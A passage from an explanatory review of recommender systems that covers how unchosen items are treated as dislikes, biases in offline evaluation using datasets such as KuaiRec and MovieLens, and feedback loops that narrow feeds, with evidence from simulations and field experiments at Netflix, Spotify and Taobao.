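| 100,000 | 1 | 1.1 |

The recommender scores items by their similarity to what a person has already chosen, then multiplies each score by the item's weight. On a large set of film ratings from MovieLens, this increased the number of different films appearing in people's top 100 by more than 280%, with no loss of accuracy. On the Netflix data, the increase was about 150%.

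So the S-shaped rule can make recommendations much more varied with little loss of accuracy. But the researchers chose the slope that gave the most variety without significantly reducing accuracy, so the slope doesn't measure exposure. They acknowledge that, for moderately popular items, it is hard to tell whether an item appeals to few people or few people have seen it.

### Choosing which blanks to count

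Some newer methods sort the blanks by how much they can be trusted. *Counterfactual Implicit Feedback Modeling*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, estimates whether a person would click an item if exposed to it. It divides person-item pairs into four groups: definite positives, and pairs where exposure is very likely, very unlikely, or unknown. It fills in the missing exposures with different levels of confidence, then learns from both single items and comparisons between them. The "unknown" group seems sensible, since the method doesn't have to treat every blank as either seen or unseen. But it still has to infer exposure from the raw feedback, so the identification problem remains.

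Wang et al. (2025), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning*, treat the blanks as a mix of positives and negatives without trying to pick out the negatives. They estimate what share of people's responses would be positive, and their method is unbiased only if that estimate is accurate.

Most recommenders do pick out negatives, because training on a few blanks for each click takes much less computation than training on billions. This is called negative sampling. The simplest method is to draw the blanks at random. Another is to choose "hard" negatives, the blanks that the current model scores highest, because the model learns most from being corrected on those. But a blank with a high score may well be something the person would like.

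In *Evidence Before Sampling* (October 2026), Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues measured this danger using KuaiRec, a video dataset in which nearly every user had been shown nearly every video. They made positive responses scarce, at about 5%, and hid three-quarters of them from the training data. Hidden positives made up 4.7% of the supposed negatives chosen by random sampling and 6.9% of the hard negatives. A Bayesian method, which estimates how likely each blank is to be a true negative, did little better than random sampling, at 4.5%. Hiding an item's positive responses makes the item look less liked, so the method rates its blanks as more likely to be true negatives.

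Their own approach, which reduced the figure to 3.2%, uses evidence from people who did have the option. They developed it with records of 10,000 customer-support conversations at the software company Intuit, covering nine products. When the company offered a customer a product, it recorded whether they bought it within 30 days. A program searches these cases for rules, such as a low account balance together with low direct deposits, that identify customers who rarely buy a particular product. Each rule must cover enough customers, improve on simpler rules, and apply to that product more than to others. A language model then rejects rules that make no business sense. Customers who fit a remaining rule but were never offered the product become the negatives.

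The researchers tested the statistical rules on customers whose decisions they knew, and 94.9% of the selected negatives were correct. They couldn't test the rules on customers who had never received an offer. The method assumes that these customers would respond like similar customers who had received one, so it relies on responses being missing at random given the recorded facts. If sales staff offered a product only to customers who had seemed interested when they talked, the rules could be wrong about everyone else.

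Choosing better negatives didn't always improve the recommender. Each model was scored on how well it ranked purchases above non-purchases. With four negatives for each purchase, random sampling scored 0.517 and the rules scored 0.581. With two, random sampling scored 0.591 and the rules 0.584, both higher than any result with four or six.

The results on KuaiRec were similarly mixed. With three-quarters of the positives hidden, the rules scored 0.134 on the same measure, random sampling 0.094 and hard negatives 0.080. With no positives hidden, random sampling scored 0.153 and the rules 0.109. Rajpal and colleagues suggest that the rules discard informative negatives, which does more harm than good when the blanks are already reliable.

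Rajpal and colleagues also tested news data from Microsoft, where the logs record which articles each reader was shown. At least 98.5% of the checkable negatives were correct under all the main methods, and the choice of method made little difference. They attribute this accuracy to the display logs, because the reader had been shown every article recorded as unclicked. But readers clicked so few of the articles that picking negatives at random would have been about as accurate.

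## Video users shown nearly every item in a test catalogue

Treating never-chosen items as disliked affects how researchers compare recommenders as well as how they train them. Trying a recommender on real users is slow and expensive, so researchers usually run an offline test on old records. They hide some of the items each person took, train the recommender on the rest, and check how near the top it ranks the hidden items. Any other item it ranks highly adds nothing to its score and pushes the hidden items further down. Otero and Parapar (2026) point out in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that these other items include ones the person would have liked but has no record of taking.

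Suppose a researcher hides two videos that someone watched and liked, and a recommender produces the list below. A common scoring rule gives a liked video in place $k$ a credit of $1/\log_2(k+1)$, so higher places count for more.

| Place | Video | Hidden by the researcher? | Would the person like it? | Credit in the usual test | Credit if every response were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Street food | No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
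| 2 | Cats | Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Guitar lesson | No | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Football | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Pottery | No | Yes | 0 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | | 0.63 | 2.52 |

The final score, NDCG, is the total divided by the best possible total. In the usual test, the best possible list has the two hidden videos at the top, for a total of 1.63, so this list scores 0.39. If every response were known and the person liked at least five videos in the catalogue, the best total would be 2.95 and this list would score 0.85.

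A rival recommender lists the two hidden videos first and then three videos the person would dislike. The usual test ranks it above the better recommender, giving it a perfect 1.00, although it would score only 0.55 if every response were known.

A test like this can't reveal the mistake in a recommender's training, because it contains the same mistake. It could even give a lower score to a recommender trained with a correction for click data, if the correction led it to recommend more videos that people hadn't come across. Reweighting the records helps only with videos that people had some chance of seeing. As *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* notes, logs contain no information about whether a person would want an item they never came across, and in many services those are the items where a recommender could help most.

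### Filling in the table

The direct solution is dense ground truth, a test set in which people responded to nearly all the options. Gao, Chen and colleagues built one in *KuaiRec* (2022), using data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The app shows one video at a time and lets users swipe to the next whenever they like, so a video in the feed is hard to miss, and skipping it is a response.

KuaiRec's sparse table covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with responses for 16.3% of the user-video pairs. Its dense table covers 1,411 of the same users and 3,327 of the same videos, with responses for 99.6% of the pairs. Even the sparse table is much fuller than the MovieLens film data that Otero and Parapar used, which has ratings for under 0.2% of its pairs. No pair appears in both KuaiRec tables, so researchers can train a recommender on the sparse table without exposing it to the responses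 in the dense one.

To build the dense table, Gao and colleagues removed advertisements, junk and spam, and picked users and videos so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. They then inserted the remaining videos into those users' feeds over 15 days. The last 0.4% is missing because some users had blocked certain authors.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that picking users and videos this way favours popular videos, and it probably favours heavy users too. They found no significant difference between the chosen users and all Kuaishou users on six features, including age and location, but this doesn't show that the chosen users' tastes were typical.

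The responses are viewing times. Gao and colleagues count a response as positive if the person spent more than twice the video's length watching it, because users pressed "like" too rarely for that to be useful. The dense table fills in missing responses, but a long viewing time doesn't necessarily mean the person liked the video. People also rewatch things that confuse or annoy them, and a ten-second clip qualifies after just over 20 seconds of viewing, while a three-minute one needs over six minutes.

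This dataset allows a direct check on how often an assumed rejection is wrong. In the version that Rajpal and colleagues used, 34.5% of responses counted as positive. When they drew user-video pairs at random and treated them as negatives, they were right only 67.7% of the time. On KuaiRand, a dataset of videos shown at random, the figure was 82.4%. The assumption was much more accurate on LaunchCast, where listeners would have given five stars to at most about 6% of the songs. These figures depend on what the researcher counts as a positive response, but assuming dislike is clearly riskier where people like many of the available items.

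### Hiding answers that the researchers already had

With a nearly full table, researchers can hide some of the responses and see how the results change. Gao and colleagues did this with eight recommenders that hold a simple conversation. At each turn, the recommender either suggests ten videos or asks whether the user would like videos about a topic such as sport. A simulated user answers from the visible part of the table. The researchers kept between 10% and 90% of the responses, choosing them at random or favouring popular or well-liked videos.

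In the more realistic version, where a user could like several videos, the ranking of the eight recommenders changed with the amount of data, even when the gaps were random. This is partly because the simulated user accepts a topic only if a visible liked video belongs to it. When most of the liked videos are hidden, the simulated user refuses topics that the real person enjoys, and recommenders that ask many questions waste their turns. The rankings changed more sharply when the visible data favoured popular or well-liked videos.

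Gao and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a version of exposure matrix factorization, a method that estimates which blanks a person saw. They ranked the recommenders by how often each made a successful suggestion within 15 turns, using nine random samples of different sizes. One recommender was ranked wrongly in five samples before the gaps were filled and in none afterwards. Another, which suggested videos at random, was ranked wrongly in three samples before and eight afterwards.

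Small random samples have a further problem, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Debias Can be Unreliable*, demonstrated on KuaiRec. Suppose a test uses 80 random videos per user and checks which liked ones a recommender puts in its top five. A video that ranks fifth among 80 would rank about 208th among all 3,327, because

$$5 \times \frac{3327}{80} \approx 208.$$

So the test measures how well the recommender fills a list of about 200 videos, although most people look at only the first few. Its results correlated above 0.9 with true performance on lists of more than 100 videos, but below 0.6 on lists shorter than ten. By the same arithmetic, a top-five test on the Yahoo data, where each listener rated ten random songs out of 1,000, measures how well a recommender fills a list of about 500 songs.

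Wang and colleagues suggest a fix that takes little extra work. A recommender can score every video in the catalogue, including those without responses, so the researcher can find the score a video needs to reach the top 50 of the whole catalogue. Among the liked videos in the random sample, the share that beat this score is an unbiased estimate of the share of all liked videos that would make the top 50.

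### Forty-five recommenders, two tests

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, asked whether the usual test ranks recommenders correctly. They took 45 models, from a plain popularity list to several kinds of matrix factorization, and trained some with different cut-offs for what counted as positive feedback. This gave 123 configurations for KuaiRec and 97 for MovieLens.

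In the sparse test, they trained each model on part of the sparse data and scored it on the rest. For KuaiRec, they hid five responses per user at a time and repeated this five times. In the dense test, they trained on all the sparse data and scored the models against the dense responses.

They compared the two orderings with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of models, this checks whether both tests agree on which is better:

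$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The value of $\tau$ is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a value of −0.5 means that the two tests put three-quarters of the pairs in opposite orders.

The researchers tried 27 versions of the sparse test. They varied the length of the list, the definition of a positive response, and whether models ranked every unseen item or a sample of 1,000. These are the lowest and highest correlations for four of the goals they set in the dense test:

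| Dataset | Goal in the dense test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | Videos watched at least twice, in the top 10 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| KuaiRec | Videos watched at least twice, in the top 100 | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| MovieLens | Films of great interest, in the top 10 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| MovieLens | Films of great interest, in the top 100 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

On KuaiRec, all 27 versions gave a negative correlation for every goal, from about −0.2 to −0.6. Suppose a designer wanted to fill a top ten with videos that people watch twice. Using the best version, the designer would have picked the better of two models only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

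The MovieLens result of 0.43 means that the tests agreed on just over 70% of pairs. It came from ranking all the films and evaluating the top 100. Sampling films in proportion to their popularity gave the best results for the top ten but the worst for the top 100. With a looser definition of interest, some of the correlations were close to zero.

A BiasedSVD model, a type of matrix factorization, came first in the dense test on KuaiRec. It ranked 35th in the sparse test that Parajuli and colleagues used for comparison, and no higher than 27th in any version of the sparse test. On MovieLens, another BiasedSVD model came first in the dense test but 40th in the sparse comparison, and its best rank in any sparse version was 23rd. Still, the top three models in the sparse test on MovieLens also did well in the dense test, where they came third, fourth and fifth.

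The third-best model on KuaiRec ranks videos by little more than their average viewing time relative to length, yet it scored 0.654 in the dense test and 0.0 in the sparse one. Missing responses could explain the gap. The model recommends videos that did well with whoever watched them, and a given person may never have come across those videos. In the sparse test, the model scores only if it recommends one of five hidden videos among thousands, while the dense test has a response for nearly every video in its table.

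### Other reasons for the reversal

Parajuli and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of missing data, and the two KuaiRec tests differ in other ways. The dense table covers a selected fifth of the users and under a third of the videos. A model could rank those videos well and still do badly on the rest of the catalogue, even if no responses were missing.

The researchers also mention that the KuaiRec tables aren't in time order, so they couldn't train on earlier viewing and test on later viewing, as they did with MovieLens. They treated the ratio of viewing time to video length as a rating, which may have hurt models designed for ratings. This can't be the full explanation, because some of those models trained on the same kind of ratio and still did very well in the dense test.

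A cleaner experiment would keep the people and videos the same and change only which responses are visible. Pereira, Said and Santos (2025) do this in *On the Reliability of Sampling Strategies in Offline Recommender Evaluation*. They simulate different exposure biases on a fully observed dataset and check common tests against the true preferences.

The MovieLens data in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (Smucker and Chamani, 2025) allow another fairly clean comparison. Smucker and Chamani recruited 51 users of the MovieLens site and ran 22 recommendation algorithms for each person. They then pooled the films near the top of that person's lists and asked how interested the person was in watching each one. This produced 31,236 judgments of films that the participants hadn't rated before.

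Smucker and Chamani then scored the 22 algorithms twice for the same 51 people with the same formula, once on hidden ratings and once on the new judgments. A list of the most-rated films ranked 11th on the hidden ratings and 19th on the new judgments. The other algorithms moved by an average of about two places, and the top four stayed in the same order. The usual test therefore favoured popular films too much but still identified the best algorithms. This weakens the case that missing responses alone caused the KuaiRec reversal.

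The MovieLens judgments are also less complete than KuaiRec's dense table. Each person judged around 600 films out of more than 31,000, and the scoring treats any film outside that pool as one the person had no interest in. The original mistake therefore remains in the better test, though on a smaller scale. Parajuli and colleagues warn that pooling and the removal of rarely rated films may favour popular films in both tests, making the two tests agree more. The 51 judges were also unusually keen, averaging 1,425 ratings each, compared with 191 for a sample of other users. They judged each film in about 20 seconds from a poster, a plot summary and similar details, so their answers show what they wanted to watch, which may differ from what they would have enjoyed.

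### Asking a language model instead

Smucker and Chamani paid participants a total of about 9,000 Canadian dollars. Otero and Parapar test a cheaper substitute, in which a language model fills in the missing judgments. The model summarizes a person's tastes from their past ratings, then judges films that have no recorded rating from that person and that various recommenders ranked near the top of their lists.

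On MovieLens, the best version reduced the rank correlation between a recommender's score and the popularity of the films it recommends by about 0.2. On a dataset of 10,000 well-known books, some versions of the same approach raised the correlation by as much as 0.18. Nearly every book in that dataset is popular, so new positive judgments mostly raised scores for recommending popular books.

Otero and Parapar checked the language model against people's film ratings, and its average error ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 stars, depending on the information it had about the person and the film. But people had chosen to rate those films, so the check doesn't measure the model's accuracy on films they never chose, which are the ones it has to judge.

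## Films, music and simulated feeds: does the mistake narrow what people choose?

A wrong guess about a video does the viewer no harm in an offline test, but a live service uses its guesses to choose what to show people. Their responses then supply the data for its next estimates. This feedback loop could make the mistake self-confirming. A category that someone has never tried would get a low estimate, so the service wouldn't show it. The service would then collect no evidence that the person would like it, and the estimate would stay low.

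### How a category disappears from a feed

Suppose a video app has ten new cooking videos and ten new travel videos every day, and shows a viewer ten of the twenty. The viewer would watch half the videos of either kind. On the first day the app has no data about the viewer, and by chance shows six cooking videos and four travel videos. The viewer watches three of the cooking videos and two of the travel videos.

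The app estimates each category's appeal by dividing the number of videos watched by the number available, so a video counts against its category even if the app never showed it. From the second day, the app fills the feed from the category with the higher estimate. On average, this happens:

| Day | Cooking videos shown | Travel videos shown | Estimated appeal of cooking | Estimated appeal of travel |
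|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The true figure is 0.50 for both. By the tenth day the cooking estimate is nearly right, and the travel estimate is too low by a factor of 25.

The app could avoid this by dividing by the number of videos it had shown. The first day's estimates would then be 3/6 and 2/4, which are equal, so the app would have no reason to drop travel. But if the viewer had happened to watch only one of the four travel videos, the travel estimate would be 0.25. It would stay too low if the app always showed the higher-rated category, because the app would never collect the evidence to correct it.

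The loop also depends on the app not exploring, meaning that it never offers a video just to learn whether the viewer likes it. Suppose it did explore, by showing one travel video a day. By the tenth day it would have shown 13, and the viewer would have watched six or seven. An app that divides videos watched by videos shown would estimate travel's appeal at about 0.5, but one that divides by videos available would still estimate it at 0.065 and would never give travel more than its one slot. So exploration does little good if the app ignores which videos it showed.

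Finally, the viewer must have no other way to reach travel videos. If they searched for one every day and watched it, the app's estimate would still be only 0.11 on the tenth day, but the viewer would be watching travel videos all the same. The feed can therefore become much narrower than the person's viewing. (An AI assistant that remembered someone's restaurant bookings and suggested only similar places could create the same loop, though the person could always ask for something else.)

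The outcome also depends on how strongly the app favours the leading category. If it divided the slots in proportion to its estimates, it would keep showing six cooking videos and four travel videos, so the chance imbalance from the first day would persist but not grow.

Even a perfect record of what the app showed can mislead, because whether someone picks a video depends on what else is on display. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, explain that an item can look unappealing because it usually appears beside popular ones. Models like the Boltzmann formula include the other options on display, but they rely on assumptions about how those options compete. Two such models can both predict that someone picks the weaker of two options 11.9% of the time, but when a third option is added, one predicts 9.0% and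 the other 5.3%. Krause and Oosterhuis's method learns the form of competition from the data. On synthetic data, it inferred preferences reliably under different patterns of choice, whereas the existing models did so only when their assumptions were right.

### Books that a library stops offering

A library can create a similar loop without a recommender by dropping ebooks that have no recorded use. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias point out that an unused ebook may also count against buying similar ones and may appear lower in search results. Each of these outcomes makes it harder for readers to find such books. Some usage reports leave out unused titles altogether.

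In one trial that Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias review, an American university gave its readers 3,186 science and engineering ebooks for a year. Readers used only 361 of them, but downloaded from those 6,810 times, or about 19 times per title. A feedback loop could produce this concentration, but so could a collection in which most titles interest nobody. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias found no study that distinguishes between these two explanations.

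Readers may still find a book that is hard to find in the library catalogue, because they can search elsewhere. In a 2021 survey of American academics, 14% said they most often began looking for scholarly material on their library's website or catalogue, compared with 29% who began with Google Scholar. But once the library has cancelled a book, a reader who finds it elsewhere may be unable to open it.

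### Simulated users who grow alike

Researchers can't easily watch a real service repeat this loop many times under controlled conditions, so many simulate it. An influential early example is Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), which simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item they hadn't chosen before.

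Users judged each item by how much they expected to enjoy it, multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place could therefore beat the item in first place only if the user expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. The users needed little advice, since on average they already knew 98% of an item's value to them. The recommender affected their choices mainly by changing the order of the list.

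Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whom the recommender considered most similar, and measured how far their choices overlapped:

$$J = \frac{\text{items that both users chose}}{\text{items that at least one of them chose}}.$$

They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained a recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained it after every round, for 90 rounds, every method except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their choices least tended to have become most like their partners.

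The difference between training once and retraining is good evidence that the loop caused the effect in this simulation. But users' choices can overlap without being narrow. Two people who both watch cooking, travel and football have very similar tastes, even though each watches a wide range.

Chaney and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence. They gave no figures, but reported that in the retrained systems this could make users less alike and increase their enjoyment at the same time. This is a fairly direct sign that how a system interprets its records contributes to the problem.

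Simulations that do measure each person's range have produced conflicting results. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues simulated recommendations for users in the MovieLens film data in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020). Prolonged use greatly reduced the variety of content, and it was difficult for a user to escape this narrowing by changing only their own ratings. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm, varying how often people accepted recommendations. On Last.fm, each person's listening became much more varied as they accepted more recommendations, whichever recommender the simulation used. On Amazon the changes were small, and with some recommenders variety dipped slightly before recovering.

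Such disagreements may arise partly from differences in what the simulated people choose without recommendations. A listener who would otherwise replay the same few albums can gain a lot of variety from almost any recommendation. The results of these simulations therefore depend on assumptions about people as well as about software.

### Language models playing the shoppers

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate each user. They tested two traditional recommenders, which score every item separately, and two generative ones, which describe each item by a short sequence of codes and produce a recommendation one code at a time. The simulated users started from the real purchase histories of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys on Amazon.

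In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every shopper five items. The language model picked one, using a profile of the shopper's interests and a memory of recent choices. The researchers then retrained the recommender on the new purchases.

The researchers measured the variety of each list by its entropy, which is 0 if all five items belong to one category and about 1.61 if they belong to five different ones. Entropy fell in most comparisons, and it usually fell faster with the traditional recommenders than with the generative ones. When items were sorted into the finest categories, one generative model, OneRec, showed more varied toys than it had at the start.

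They also measured how much different shoppers' lists overlapped and how unevenly the recommender chose items from the catalogue. The second measure is 0 if every item appears equally often and close to 1 if a few items fill nearly all the places in the lists.

| Recommender | Type | Overlap between shoppers at the end, office products | Overlap at the end, toys | Unevenness across toys, first and last cycle |
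|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products fit this conclusion well, but those for toys are less clear. On toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four models, and both generative models concentrated on a small part of the catalogue from the start.

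The codes also showed some narrowing inside the generative models. The first code in TIGER's sequence selects a broad region of the catalogue. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. The later codes stayed more varied, so shoppers still saw different items, but from fewer regions.

The simulated shoppers had to pick one of the five items every time, so they couldn't refuse them all, search for something else or leave the site. A shopper who disliked all five would still have given a positive response to the least bad one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their simulated shoppers against real behaviour on the same data, and that they ran each configuration only once. They therefore advise using the results to compare recommenders, not to estimate how much real people's feeds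 narrow.

### Film viewers who took the advice

Real people may narrow their choices even without a recommender, either because they find out what they like and settle into it or because, like the London commuters, they stop looking too soon. To blame a recommender for the narrowing, a researcher needs to know what people would have chosen without it.

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) examined this question using the ratings of MovieLens users. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because the site had chosen those films, and those from the next three months, when users might still have been rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used a database of descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half their blocks with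 users who had never taken any.

The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, and so did the films people rated. But choices narrowed less among users who took recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen suggests that choices naturally narrow as tastes develop, and that a recommender can slow this down.

That is a reasonable reading, since people who never took the advice narrowed their choices anyway. But users chose their own groups, and those who accept recommendations may be more curious to begin with, which could explain the difference. The study also relies on the films people chose to rate, which may be a poor sample of what they watched.

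### Music chosen by the listener and by the service

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, came to a less favourable conclusion about recommendations. Their main dataset covered more than 100 million listeners in July 2019. They represented each song by a list of 40 numbers, calculated so that songs that often share a playlist have similar lists. A listener's score is

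$$\text{GS} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu),$$

where $s_j$ is the list for song $j$, $w_j$ is the number of times the listener played it, and $\mu$ is the average of everything they played. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Someone who plays a single song all month scores 1, and someone who divides their time equally between two unrelated songs scores about 0.71, so a high score means narrow listening.

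Spotify chose a narrower range of music for the vast majority of paying subscribers than they chose for themselves. In a subsequent analysis covering a full year, listeners whose range widened also moved away from recommended music towards their own choices.

Anderson and colleagues report this only as an association. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want a change. The "recommended" category also included radio stations built around a single song, which are designed to play a narrow range of music.

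The MovieLens and Spotify findings can both be true. Suppose someone chooses rock and folk, and also plays a jazz playlist that the service recommended. The recommended music is narrower than the music they chose, but it makes their listening as a whole broader. Anderson and colleagues compared two parts of the same person's listening, whereas Nguyen compared how the whole range changed for two groups of people.

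Listeners' scores on Spotify were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. Taste could still have narrowed overall, because a correlation shows only whether the people with the broadest taste one year are still among the broadest the next. It would stay the same if everyone's score rose by an equal amount.

A randomized experiment on Spotify provides stronger evidence that personalization can narrow an individual's choices. Some users received podcast suggestions based on the music they played, while others received the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. The personalized suggestions led people to play more podcasts, but each person's selection became less varied, while variety across all users increased. A service can therefore narrow each person's choices while making people less alike, the opposite of the pattern in Chaney and colleagues'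 simulation.

The effect may also depend on the listener. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors could affect variety in opposite ways, depending on the type of user. It also found that French radio stations usually repeated songs more than streaming listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists, so switching from a recommender to the radio might not increase variety.

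### What happened when Netflix improved its recommender

Recent field experiments can separate the effect of a system from that of its users because they assign versions to users at random. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made.

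The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles. Concentration, measured as the sum of each title's squared share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. This measure is 0.5 if two titles split everything equally and 0.1 if ten do. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles, which is about a quarter of a title more for someone who would otherwise have played 20.

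Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender recommends a popular title whenever it can't predict what a person would like best. A better recommender learns more from the same records, so it does this less often. This can weaken the loop without deliberate exploration, but only for titles that already have enough data. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. If some of these titles would appeal to many people, the improvements did little to reveal them.

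The study compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so it can't show whether people would watch more widely without a recommender. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project. Watching more titles also doesn't necessarily mean watching a wider range, since someone who watches crime dramas could simply add another one.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of viewers' choices to compare Netflix's current recommender with less similar alternatives. It estimates that the current system leads to much more varied viewing than either a list of popular titles or the matrix factorization Netflix used ten years earlier. It also estimates that random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16% and add very little variety. This suggests that showing people more unfamiliar titles isn't enough to broaden what they watch, because they may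 ignore them.

### One video that changed the feed

An experiment on a Chinese video app comes closer to testing the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week in 2022 when the app promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. For a random group of users, the app raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Each user therefore received at most one boosted video, while the app typically shows a user about 400 videos a day.

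Late-night use rose by 14.75% in this group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The mix of videos also changed. Over those eight weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed was 0.58% higher in relative terms than in the control group, while games rose by 3.89% and books fell by 2.41%.

Luo and colleagues infer that the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign forced the app to show them more, and their responses then changed its later recommendations. Two findings support this explanation. The feed stayed different after the promotion ended, and categories related to celebrity content tended to gain the most.

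The effect is surprisingly large, though. Only about 16% more of the promoted group than of the control group saw a reminder, so the estimate implies that seeing one raised a person's late-night use by 93%. Celebrity entertainment already made up about 2% of the average feed, or eight videos a day, so most users had probably come across it. Alternatively, people who stay up later may watch different things at that hour, and the app may have adjusted to that.

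If Luo and colleagues are right, the experiment shows that a small amount of exploration can bring a neglected category back into feeds. It doesn't show that feeds became more varied overall, because the added games items replaced items about books, news and other subjects.

Another way to break the loop is to let people correct what the system has inferred about them. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) tested a news recommender that showed readers the political and topical interests it had inferred and let them change these. This helped readers notice that they were in a bubble, and most ended up with less extreme news. But some moved to more extreme news, and many who moved to the centre saw a smaller range of political views than before, so people evidently ask for some of the narrowing themselves.

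### From a narrower feed to a narrower life

Most of these studies measure what people see or choose on a single service. Suppose someone watches cooking and travel videos equally on one app. If that app stops showing travel videos and they start watching them on another, the first app's records will show their interests shrinking by half, although they are watching what they watched before. The second app's records may wrongly suggest that they care only about travel.

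Conversely, a service might show a person a steady variety of videos while taking up time they used to spend on reading, sport or friends. Users of the Chinese app spent an average of 1.8 hours a day on it. Measuring the variety of videos they watched doesn't show which activities that time replaced.

Researchers would have to follow the same people across services and away from screens to find out whether their lives are getting narrower. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta and colleagues that did part of this by tracking music listening across many streaming platforms. People who took up streaming listened to more music, and to more varied music. This may reflect easy access to a huge catalogue as well as recommendations, and the study covers only music.

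## Taobao: offering people categories they have not recently seen

Inverse propensity weighting can't help with a kind of video that an app never offers, because there are no responses to weight. The other remedy is to offer the option and see how people respond. The Chinese video app with the bedtime reminders did this by accident, while Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, does it deliberately.

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, November 2026) describes Taobao's system, which had been running for more than six months in a short-video feed with tens of millions of daily users. A category counts as new to a user if the feed has shown them nothing from it for 15 days. By this definition, new categories made up only 6.2% of what the feed displayed. The definition is loose, because someone who had scrolled past gardening videos for months would count as new to gardening after 15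 days without any.

### A second chance for near misses

When a user opens the feed, a quick search picks a pool of candidates from the catalogue. A slower model, the ranker, then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each of several hundred candidates, and the feed displays a few of the best. Most services discard the other scores. Taobao's system uses them as follows:

1. After each ranking, it saves the 200 highest-scoring items that the feed didn't display.
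2. Every day, it combines each user's saved items from the past 30 days, up to a limit of 10,000.
3. It removes items from any category that the feed has shown the user in the past 15 days.
4. When the user next opens the feed, up to 1,000 of the remaining items join the pool, and the ranker scores them along with everything else.

Suppose a pottery video ranked 14th when the feed had room for ten. The quick search might not pick it again for weeks. The new system repeatedly returns it to the candidate pool, so it may be shown on a day when the other candidates rank lower.

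Fan and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning users to the ordinary feed or the new one for more than a week. In the new feed, the number of new categories users encountered rose by 3.47%, the variety of content displayed by 8.47%, and the number of videos watched to the end by 2.62%. Total views rose by 0.36%, which could be due to chance. The first two gains were smaller when averaged per user, at 1.89% and 1.69%, so someone who would have encountered 50 new categories in the ordinary feed encountered about 51 in the new one.

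The first two measures describe what the feed displayed, which the system was designed to change. The completed views are better evidence that people welcomed the change. Of the items that reached the screen through the new system, 85.9% came from new categories, and people were about as likely to watch them for a reasonable time as anything else in the feed.

The researchers also tried two simpler versions:

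| Items added to the pool | Newly met categories | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring items from the past 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% (not significant) |
| High-scoring items from the past day | +0.55% (not significant) | +0.02% (not significant) |
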